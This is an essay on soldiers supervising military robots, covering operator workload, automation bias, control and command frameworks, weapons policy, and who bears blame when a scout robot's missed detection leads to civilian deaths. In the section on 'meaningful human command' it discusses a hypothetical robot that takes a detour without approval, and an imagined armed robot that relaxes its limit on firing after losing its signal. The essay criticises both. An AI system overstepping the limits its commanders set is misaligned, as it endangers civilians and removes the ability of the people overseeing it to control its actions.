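Suppose a squad waits behind a wall while its robot searches the third floor of the building opposite. The soldier with the tablet has to watch the screen, so he cannot also watch the windows above him. He needs time to interpret the picture before the robot or the squad acts on it. The radio has to carry the picture out of the building and his orders back in. He also has to know what sort of mistakes the robot makes and be able to stop it.

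These needs depend on each other. In the US Army's drone tests, video sent through five walls from one drone arrived about 8 seconds late. An operator who pressed "stop" as soon as he saw a child would be reacting to what happened 8 seconds earlier. In that time, a robot walking at 0.4 metres a second would have gone about 3 metres further, which hardly matters if it is unarmed, but a machine gun firing ten rounds a second could have fired 80 rounds.

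*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes four requirements that earlier definitions of human control have in common. Operators need training and clear information. They need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The machine has to be predictable and thoroughly tested. The army needs a system of accountability that covers the machine from design to retirement. Once fighting starts, the soldier operating the robot can do almost nothing about most of these requirements, so whether he can supervise it depends largely on what engineers, trainers and planners did months earlier.

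### How many robots can one soldier watch?

Remote operation gives a person the most control, because the robot does nothing without an order, but it also takes the most soldiers. A US Army rifle squad has nine. If one steers the robot and another guards him while he looks at the screen, seven are left for other tasks. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) points out that remote operation can also fail altogether. The radio may not work indoors or under jamming, events may move too fast, or there may be more robots than people to steer them.

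The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle. They divided the time a robot can work alone by the time it then needs from its operator, and added one. A remotely operated robot cannot work alone, so one person can handle only one. If each robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle 9/1 + 1 = 10 robots. In a building full of closed doors, the same robots might each need a minute and a half of help after every three minutes, which reduces the number to 3/1.5 + 1 = 3.

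Even these numbers hold only if the operator does nothing else. A soldier who can spare a fifth of his time for the screen could handle two robots if each needed one minute in ten, but not even one in the building full of closed doors, where a robot would take up a third of his time. Autonomy reduces the number of operators needed because people see less of what the robots do, and someone in charge of ten robots leaves each of them unwatched for nine minutes out of ten.

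DARPA tried much larger numbers of robots in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which sent swarms of cheap drones and ground robots into Army urban training sites. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), one team designed its system to let a single operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. In the final exercise, that team's commander ran missions with about 100. The commander assigned tasks to groups of robots, and software worked out their movements.

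Oregon State University, whose researchers took part, announced that one person could supervise more than 100 robots without "an undue workload". Julie Adams, one of the researchers, was more precise in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. She said the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions.

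This result is impressive for fighting forest fires or delivering parcels, which the university also had in mind, but it is less reassuring for infantry. A team clears a room in seconds, so a few minutes of overload could last the whole fight.

Running a swarm also takes more than one person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided its people into five roles. A commander set the objectives, an operator directed the swarm, an engineer monitored the robots' condition, and a field officer led support staff on the ground. An army that counted only the operator would badly underestimate how many soldiers it needed to run its robots.

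### Does a human supervisor help?

CSIRO Data61, the Australian team that tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge, tested whether its robots did better with a human operator. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports 16 outdoor search missions totalling ten hours, some with an operator and some without. With an operator, the robots found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety incidents. But the teams with an operator responded more slowly to what the robots reported, and in routine conditions the robots found about as many objects without one.

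The operators let the robots drive themselves most of the time. They stepped in mainly to send a robot to a promising area or to guide it through a place where it was likely to fail. A person seems to help most when something unusual happens, which is difficult for a soldier under fire, who has to notice it while busy with something else. The operators trusted the robots more after watching them work, but did not always understand why the robots behaved as they did.

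### Trusting a machine too much, or too little

Automation bias can make a person a poor check on a machine. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had software meant to alert them to anything important. When the software missed an event that the gauges showed, these students noticed it only about 59 per cent of the time. Students without the software noticed 97 per cent.

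People do not always become wary of a machine after seeing it fail. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide people to a room. A fire alarm then went off and smoke filled the corridor. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of going back the way they had come, although half had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier.

People can also give up on a machine too quickly. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, participants used software to help them judge whether photographs of open country contained a camouflaged soldier. Those who saw the software make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

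A soldier outside a doorway is more like the people in the smoke than the people looking at photographs, because he is frightened, has little time, and has an answer from the robot. An operator further away can be more sceptical if nobody hurries him.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of a Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The American crew believed it was heading for them and fired, killing both airmen. The crew could have held fire, but they had too little time and information to make that decision well.

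The supervisor's care can matter as much as the software's accuracy. In the invented test described earlier, the software flagged 9 fighters and about 50 civilians. A supervisor who rejects nine out of ten of the mistaken flags leaves about 5 civilians among the suspected fighters. A tired supervisor who rejects only half leaves about 25, putting five times as many civilians in danger with the same software.

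Armies could train supervisors to be more sceptical, though a simulator may not be the best place to do it. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people protected computer servers in two university buildings from pretend hackers, with a patrol robot in each server room. Half did this in the real buildings and half in an on-screen simulation. The two groups performed about equally well and rated the robots similarly for trust.

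However, participants behaved differently in the two settings. In the real buildings, most stayed in the monitoring room. They often wanted to see an intruder for themselves, and one called the robots "glorified security cameras". In the simulation, people patrolled more and tended to describe the robots as assistants. By the last of three trials, the real task was also more tiring, with an overall workload score of 0.70 against 0.58, mostly because people had to walk. That difference was barely statistically significant, and there was no clear difference across all three trials.

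This was a small study of mostly young people on a campus, so it can't show how soldiers would behave in battle, but it is a reason to be careful with simulated trials. A soldier who relies on a robot in a simulator may want to check everything in a real building, and the squad would then move more slowly than a commander had planned from the simulator's results.

### From a scout's report to an attack

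Under DARPA's URSA, a person would have decided whether to escalate, but only after software had collected and summarised the evidence. The divided-city scenario in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* shows how such a decision might arise. The German sensor company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB wrote the scenario as a concept, and nobody has tested it in the field.

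The AI assistant reports a vehicle to the operator in a chat window and predicts that the threat from it will grow. The operator asks what he can do. The assistant predicts the vehicle's route and identifies an area along it where the army's rules would allow an attack without harming civilians or protected buildings. When the target reaches that area, the assistant reports that it is now valid. The operator verifies this and approves it.

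A person makes the final decision, but the question has changed. At the start, the operator needed to know who was in the vehicle. By the end, he is checking whether it has crossed a line on the map, which is much easier to determine but doesn't establish who is inside. The white paper's description also changes from "a vehicle" in the first report to a "hostile convoy" in the last, and an operator should ask about that change.

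A second vehicle in the same scenario is handled much better. It is armoured and stops near a school, so the assistant advises that it is not a valid target. The cameras then detect movement around it but are too far away to show what is moving, so the assistant recommends sending a drone, which finds the wounded soldiers. The drone gives the operator new evidence, which the approval of the first target did not provide.

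| Step | What the software does | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | Nothing yet | Which people and places the rules protect |
| Detection | Finds and classifies a vehicle | Little, unless someone also watches the video |
| Alert | Sends a message | Whether to take a closer look |
| Recommendation | Proposes where to attack | Whether to ask who is in the vehicle |
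| Approval | Waits for an answer | The whole outcome, given time and separate evidence |
| Fire | May guide the weapon | Little, unless the operator can divert it |

The people who write the rules into the software may have more influence than the operator. If they list schools and hospitals but forget that families may be sheltering in a car park, the software will not warn the operator about the car park. The white paper acknowledges that such lists are hard to build. A language model could look up further rules when the list has a gap, but it might use information that is out of date or wrong.

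The white paper also proposes to show the operator why the software reached its conclusion. In a naval example, the software leans towards classifying a fishing boat as a military vessel. A coloured overlay shows that the boat's harpoon caused the mistake, so the operator can correct it. This would help with errors that look silly to a person. It would help less if the software highlighted a real rifle on the shoulder of a shopkeeper guarding his shop.

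In an infantry squad, the path from report to attack may be shorter and much less formal. A squad leader who hears the operator say "one armed, back room" over the radio may throw a grenade without seeing the picture, but one who hears "someone holding something long" may ask for another look. Armies that want a human decision before an attack should therefore train operators to describe what they see as well as to use the screen.

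### Should a person control, command or handle the machine?

Van Diggelen and his colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have proposed the strictest recent version of meaningful human control. It requires people to make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects values such as safety or privacy, though a machine may carry it out. A guided torpedo meets this standard because the crew that fires it has already chosen the ship. An uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat might not meet it, because the boat has some freedom to interpret its orders. Van Diggelen and his colleagues admit that the boundary between the two is unclear.

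People can make these decisions in advance or as events unfold. A commander has time to think before the mission but does not know what the robot will find. Once the robot is inside, the operator can see what it has found but may have only seconds to decide. Combining the two usually works best. For example, a commander could order that the robot must never enter an occupied bedroom without permission, and the operator could then decide whether to allow each entry.

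The researchers had eight soldiers try out such a team in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill. They searched for victims after an explosion in a block of flats, helped by unarmed robot dogs. The soldiers wanted to stay in control, but some objected to approving many of the robot's actions because this would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight, as a scout usually is. One complaint was that a camera 70 centimetres off the ground would miss things a standing person could see.

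A simulator test with eight people is weak evidence, but their complaint about workload is plausible, and workload is a serious problem for this kind of control. Making more decisions in advance would leave the operator less to attend to, but those decisions may not fit the situation. For armed robots, van Diggelen and colleagues suggest the simpler solution of allowing them on open battlefields and banning them from cities. Navies already do something similar with the Goalkeeper gun, which they allow to fire by itself only at fast incoming missiles in open water.

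Hepworth and colleagues think that close control wastes the advantages of autonomy. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a commander gives a machine a purpose and limits, as he would a junior officer, and lets it choose the method. They illustrate this with an invented story about a robot carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the robot to report back, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The robot's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval, which the commander gives afterwards.

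That was probably the right choice for the wounded man, who might have died if the robot had waited. But the same freedom would be alarming in an armed robot. Suppose its orders are to shoot only people who are clearly holding weapons and to refer doubtful cases to a human. If it lost the signal and then found a doubtful case, it could relax the limit to serve the purpose of the mission. Hepworth and colleagues want firm limits on what a machine may do, yet the robot in their story succeeds by crossing one. Their idea is safer if a machine may relax limits on its route or speed but never those that protect other people.

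Software could also adjust a machine's freedom automatically. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a planner and an AI system weighing civilian harm before a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The system's authority changes at a rate of 0.45 times the planner's trust, plus 0.35 times their shared understanding of the situation, minus 0.25 times the uncertainty. At the starting values, the rate is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18. The terms for shared understanding and uncertainty cancel out, so the system gains authority only because the planner trusts it somewhat, which looks like a poor reason given the experiments on automation bias.

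Later in the simulation, trust collapses before the software can gradually reduce the system's authority, so the system loses that authority all at once. The simulation's numbers are assumptions, so they do not show how often this would happen. But a sudden handover is dangerous because the supervisor may have to make a difficult decision with no time to find out what is going on.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares a soldier supervising a machine to a military dog handler. A handler cannot explain exactly why the dog behaves as it does but knows the dog well enough to sense when something is wrong. Wood wants soldiers to work with a system while engineers are still training it, try to trick it, and stay involved when technicians repair it. In the field, the handler's job includes stopping an attack that would put civilians in too much danger.

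This is good advice on training because it gives soldiers first-hand knowledge of how a machine fails, but it helps less with rare failures. If a robot makes a certain mistake once in 500 searches, a handler who has watched 100 searches has about an 82 per cent chance of never having seen it (0.998^100). A software update may also change the behaviour of every robot overnight, which does not happen with dogs. Wood recognises that one mistake can spread across many networked machines.

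Handlers may also become too fond of their machines. Wood describes a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot. An army that sends robots first to protect its soldiers has to train those soldiers to leave the robots behind.

The three proposals suit different jobs. Broad orders are enough for choosing a route, because a bad choice usually means losing only time or a robot. A decision to enter an occupied home needs closer control. If the robot is armed, someone should choose each target and look at a current picture before firing. Wood's kind of training would help with all of these, although a squad would soon run short of infantry if every robot had its own handler.

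### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in full in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials have to review most of them before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

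The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding when and where to release the weapon, if officials considered that appropriate. Osteen's assurance that the United States would always keep a human in the loop therefore goes further than the 2023 policy. The directive also requires personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology but, as Wood notes, does not explain how they should get it.

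Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects are too unpredictable. It would allow others only under restrictions, such as using them where no civilians are present and ensuring that a person can supervise them and switch them off in time. A robot that chose which people to shoot in an inhabited block of flats would break both the ban and the restriction on civilians. A robot gun that a person aimed and fired would not count as an autonomous weapon. These recommendations do not bind governments.

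Governments have discussed binding rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most participating governments thought existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

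Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker during the last night. At around two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold is a critic of the outcome, but the final decision supports this account: a group of government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

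The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The Red Cross has the better case, because the United States and Russia can each still block a binding agreement in 2028. States that want one sooner could negotiate it elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join.

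Existing law already applies to these weapons, as Russia says, but it does not specify how many robots one person may supervise or how long that person must have to examine an image. The experts' preferred phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", does not specify these limits either. Armies could set such limits without waiting for a treaty. For example, they could allow each operator only one armed robot and make the robot hold its fire whenever the video is more than half a second late.

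## Who answers when a machine's mistake kills someone?

Several people may share the blame when soldiers kill civilians whom a robot failed to detect, but a court may be unable to convict any of them. A war crime normally requires that someone intended the harm, knew it would happen or consciously ignored the risk, so an honest mistake does not normally qualify. The state may still owe the victims compensation. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon really chose its own targets, nobody could fairly be blamed for its crimes. His critics reply that the people who build, test and deploy a machine must answer for how reliable it is, but nobody has set the standard of reliability this would require.

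### A family behind a bed

Suppose a squad is taking fire from a house. It sends in an unarmed robot, whose software reports one armed man in the back room and no civilians. A soldier throws a grenade through the door. It kills the gunman, along with a couple and their two children, who were hiding under blankets behind an upturned bed.

Investigators later look at the robot's test results. The software had found 95 per cent of people in plain view, but 65 per cent of people under covers or behind furniture. Only one in ten of the people in the tests was hidden, so the overall figure was 92 per cent. The army's tester reported all three figures, but the commander's briefing included only the overall one, and the squad heard only that the robot was reliable.

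| | What they knew | What they owed the family |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | The robot had reported no civilians | Some doubt, if the gunfire allowed it, and a less destructive method if one would work |
| Commander | The robot found 92 per cent of people | To ask whom it missed, and to tell the squad |
| Tester | It missed 35 per cent of hidden people | Tests in realistic rooms, and a warning the commander would notice |
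| Manufacturer | Whatever its own tests had shown | A sound design and a clear account of its limits |
| State | How its army tests and uses robots | A reliability standard, training, an honest investigation and compensation |

The soldier caused the deaths most directly but knew the least. The US Army allows a grenade followed by automatic fire only where civilians are highly unlikely to be present, and the robot had given him reason to think this was such a place. The commander had more time and should have realised that families under attack hide. But the staff officer who shortened the briefing and never thought about the robot again may have failed worst.

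### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In Sparrow's own example, the killing is more deliberate: an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an autonomous aircraft does it.

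The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, the programmers can no longer predict or control what it does, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more obvious person to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. But shells do not choose their targets, and Sparrow thinks that if a machine does, the army would be punishing the officer for a decision they did not control.

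Putting the machine on trial makes sense only if punishment could make it suffer in a way that people might pity. A machine that could suffer this way would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would achieve nothing.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that adults do not fully control them but too young to bear the blame. He thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, partly out of respect for the enemy and partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that isolated accidents will happen, but he objects to weapons that typically leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly answer.

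Sparrow's argument does not fit the robot in the house well. The robot attacked nobody, and a soldier decided to throw the grenade. Sparrow does raise a similar problem about fighter pilots who rely on software to label aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether they are still responsible if the label is wrong. But the robot had no aims of its own, and its software failed to detect four people under blankets. Where a thing has little or no autonomy, Sparrow places any responsibility on the person who put it there. His argument therefore gives little reason to fear a gap in responsibility here, although it does not settle how the soldier, commander and tester should share the blame.

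Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing, such as a senior officer, could accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, which they call a "blank check". This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the officer would have agreed to it. It would also give the officer a strong reason to read the full test report. But signing a form does not make someone guilty, and an ambitious officer might sign regardless of the test results.

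### Children, bridges and drugs

Simpson and Müller accept that some killings leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody is fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, this was such a case. But Simpson and Müller think child soldiers are a poor example. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into killing, so Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the deaths. The same reasoning applies to less wicked people. An adult who gives a learner driver the keys and lets him drive off alone is negligent because the learner is only partly competent. An army that arms a partly competent machine is negligent for the same reason.

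Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* discusses Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi girl and her family with the help of other soldiers. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman holds Green guilty but also blames the leaders who kept him on duty. A commander who knew that a robot missed hidden families, and sent it in without telling the squad, would deserve blame for a similar reason, even though nobody in the squad meant any harm.

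Simpson and Müller then consider bridges, each of which has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it must meet before anyone may use it. A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons and survive earthquakes of a certain strength. If the engineer puts too much sand in the concrete and the bridge collapses, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If someone drives a 7-ton lorry across, the driver is to blame. But if a sound bridge collapses after rain so heavy that it falls only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used up money needed elsewhere.

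Their other example is mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose that no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate. A single case doesn't show whether the drug meets this standard, which depends on what happens to everyone who takes it. If the drug does meet it, the company is not to blame for that patient's suffering, because blame requires a failure to do what one should have done. The company is still responsible, because it knowingly sold a product that carried the risk, and it may owe compensation.

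For weapons, this means an army might permissibly use a robot that attacked one civilian for every 100 fighters. If the government had set a proper standard, the engineers had met it and the commander had kept to the permitted uses, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller accept this result. They also think governments have a duty to regulate such machines and are to blame if they do not.

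The four deaths in the back room are a single case, so they cannot show whether the robot was good enough. The investigators know that it missed 35 per cent of hidden people, but nobody had decided what share it was allowed to miss. Without a limit, the manufacturer cannot show that it met the standard, and the commander has no rule to break. On Simpson and Müller's account, much of the blame then falls on the government.

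Their reply is easier to accept for an unarmed scout than for an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack. But a scout is harder to regulate in another way. An engineer knows what loads a bridge is meant to carry, while the harm from a scout's mistake depends on what soldiers do after reading its report. A robot that misses a third of hidden people may be good enough for choosing which door to try, but it is nowhere near good enough for deciding where to throw a grenade. A tolerance level for a scout therefore has to specify what soldiers may do based on its report.

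### Is the risk fairly shared?

A robot may protect soldiers but endanger residents, who never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller work out when this is fair by adapting an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
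| Protect most, endanger a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Putting a minority at greater risk causes fewer deaths than protecting everyone equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of the rest, and nobody could justify that to them. Unequal protection is easier to defend when everyone becomes safer. Simpson and Müller think robots can meet this condition. Soldiers may gain much more safety than residents, provided that residents face less danger than they would from an army without robots, and that this danger is as low as the technology allows.

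This is a sensible test, but the average risk can fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose that without robots each of 1,000 residents has a 1 per cent chance of being killed, so 10 die on average. With robots, soldiers take more care around the people the robots find and less care in rooms the robots report as empty. The risk falls to 0.2 per cent for the 900 residents in plain view but rises to 3 per cent for the 100 who are hidden. On average, 1.8 of the first group and 3 of the second now die, or 4.8 in all.

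The average risk has halved, but the people under the blankets are three times as likely to die. Some of them will be small children or people too ill to leave. They are Lenman's endangered minority, and Simpson and Müller's own principle would forbid this. A tolerance level therefore needs a separate limit for people who are hard to detect, and the commander's figure of 92 per cent would not be enough.

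### How would anyone measure the standard?

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded testing framework that shows how much work this involves. The framework breaks five broad principles, such as reliability, into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 things that a computer can check in a simulation. In one example, a drone passes a check if its software detects a vehicle with confidence above 0.35 in at least half of the camera frames that should show it.

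The framework also rates each simulation's difficulty. For spotting vehicles, it rates rain, fog, the time of day and the drone's altitude, and uses the lowest of the four ratings. If light rain rates 20 and the other factors rate higher, the whole test rates 20. This stops a drone from earning a high score just because one condition was difficult, although thick fog alone may be enough to hide a person.

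The drone then gets a score for the difficulty it handled and a separate pass rate, and reading either without the other is dangerous. In a worked example, a drone passes three checks rated 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest of these, 30. On the next run it fails the easiest check, and because failed checks do not count towards the score, its score rises to 50. The failure shows only in the pass rate, which drops from 100 to 67 per cent. A commander whose briefing left out the pass rate would think the drone had improved.

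Diller and colleagues tried the framework on a simulated quadcopter that searched for military targets such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 set-ups that varied in concealment and in the number and closeness of civilians. The drone was good at recognising both bystanders and enemy vehicles, and it usually completed its mission. But it often failed to hold back from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy conditions. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. The finding is valuable because a test of recognition alone would have missed this danger.

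The trial did not show how a real drone would perform, let alone whether a robot can find a family behind a bed. Simulation cannot measure some things, such as whether an off switch works or whether the machine can withstand enemy tampering. REBAR also does not specify what pass rate is good enough. Its users can adjust the difficulty ratings, and each check has its own threshold, so an army could make a robot look better by choosing lenient settings. A government would need to fix these settings before testing began.

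A strict standard also requires many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot misses fewer than one hidden family in 100, a tester would need about 300 searches in a row without a miss (0.99^300 is about 0.05). Simulation makes that many searches practical, but the result means little unless the simulated families hide the way real ones do.

An international standard is unlikely soon, given the weak outcome of the Geneva conference that Løvold described.

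### When is a mistake a war crime?

The soldier who threw the grenade probably committed no war crime. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* explains that the treaty governing the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Customary international law sometimes also accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk. An honest mistake rules out all of these, even if it was grossly negligent. In one of Heller's examples, a soldier who kills a child because he mistakes a stuffed toy for a grenade is not a war criminal.

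A soldier who trusts a robot too readily because of automation bias is at worst careless. But if he had seen a small foot under the blanket and thrown the grenade anyway, the robot's report would not excuse him.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes their troops commit if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. None did here, so it does not cover a commander who never asked what the robot missed, even though the words "should have known" seem to fit. A commander who had read the 65 per cent figure and kept it from the squad would be in more trouble, because a prosecutor could argue that withholding it was reckless in itself.

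Critics of autonomous weapons worry that so many people help to build and use them that each can blame another. Heller replies that involving more people also makes it more likely that at least one of them knew about a weapon's fault. Suppose a programmer knows that a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, and an officer who does not know this uses it. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That may be optimistic, since the programmer's lawyer could argue that the officer committed no crime, so the programmer could not have abetted one.

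Heller mainly argues that the same gap exists when soldiers make mistakes without any robot, and an Australian case supports him. In February 2009 Australian commandos raided a home in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, came under fire from a man who seems to have been defending his family, and killed an adult and five children. According to SBS's *Defence reveals details of Afghan tragedy*, the commandos allegedly knew women and children were inside a room when they threw in a grenade.

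Naharnet's *3 Australian Commandos Cleared of 6 Afghan Deaths* reports that the three commandos were the first Australian soldiers to face manslaughter charges over civilian deaths in battle, and that more than 20,000 people signed a petition to have the charges dropped. The chief military judge ruled that soldiers had no legal duty of care to civilians in combat. The military had withdrawn the last of the charges by the end of August 2011, according to Pakistan Today's *Afghan charges against Australian soldier dropped* (2011). The judge's ruling does not bind other countries. But if this case never reached trial, a soldier who had good reason to believe there were no civilians in the room is unlikely to be prosecuted.

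Robots could make prosecutions harder or easier. They give soldiers a better excuse, because "the robot reported no civilians" is more convincing than "I didn't think anyone was there". But robot programs also produce test reports and emails that can prove what someone further up knew.

### Can the family get compensation?

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes each side responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The family's relatives would still need to show that the state broke a rule. They could argue that the army breached its duty to take feasible precautions by sending in a squad without telling it about the robot's main weakness. If the army had taken every feasible precaution, the deaths might be a lawful accident, and any payment would be voluntary.

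In practice, relatives usually depend on their own government to make the claim. In July 1988 an American warship, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability, and no judge ever ruled on who was at fault.

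American law also shields the US government from lawsuits over its forces' combat activities in wartime, so relatives might sue the robot's manufacturer instead, but manufacturers have some protection too. In Boyle, a 1988 case, the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers involved.

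The manufacturer could use this defence if the army had specified exactly how confident the software must be before it reports a person. Its case would be much weaker if the army had ordered a robot that finds people and left the details to the company, or had bought a stock model. A company that knew about the 65 per cent figure and hid it would probably lose the defence.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court of the United States further narrowed contractors' protection from lawsuits. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up on the base, fracturing the skull of an American soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army mainly blamed the contractor, Fluor, for failing to supervise the man. Lower courts threw out Hencely's lawsuit because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the suit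 could go ahead, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* notes that the decision also overrides the tests that other federal appeals courts had used.

Robot manufacturers can therefore no longer count on protection just because their product failed in a war zone. But this tests the grenade case only indirectly. No software had misidentified anyone, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether Fluor was negligent. Hencely was also an American who sued an American company at home. An Afghan or Iraqi family would have to find a lawyer, establish which country's law applied and obtain records that the army may have classified. The dissenting judges worried about this kind of disclosure.

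### The nearest person takes the blame

Even if courts rarely convict anyone, the blame may still fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. The person protects the technology by taking the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early news reports blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps when the reactor needed cooling. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored a recurring blockage that set off the accident. The operators did make mistakes, largely because of misleading instrument readings.

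Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame, but Uber had designed the test and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

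In the grenade case, the soldier who threw the grenade and the operator who passed on "no civilians" are most likely to take the blame. Since the law protects honest mistakes, they may face a reprimand, a ruined career or their names in the newspapers rather than prison. The staff officer who shortened the briefing may never hear about it. Soldiers can also use a machine as an excuse. A squad that would have thrown the grenade anyway could blame the robot, and investigators would need good records to discover this.

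### What investigators would need

The simulated drone in REBAR recorded its movements, the objects it recognised and the decisions it made. Diller and colleagues point out that such records help to distinguish a failure to see something from a failure to reason about it. For the grenade case, investigators would need several other things:

- the original camera, thermal and lidar data, because a list of the people detected cannot show who was missed
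- the software version and its settings on that day
- a map of the parts of the room that the robot had not seen
- the operator's screen as it looked at the time, and the squad's radio messages
- the test results, with a record of who received them

The original images matter most. If one shows a faint warm patch behind the bed that the software scored just below the threshold for reporting a person, investigators should ask who chose that threshold and whether the operator could have looked at the image. If the bed blocked the robot's view completely, they should ask why the report read "no civilians" when it should have listed part of the room as out of sight. That would be a fault in the report's design, which a manufacturer could fix cheaply.

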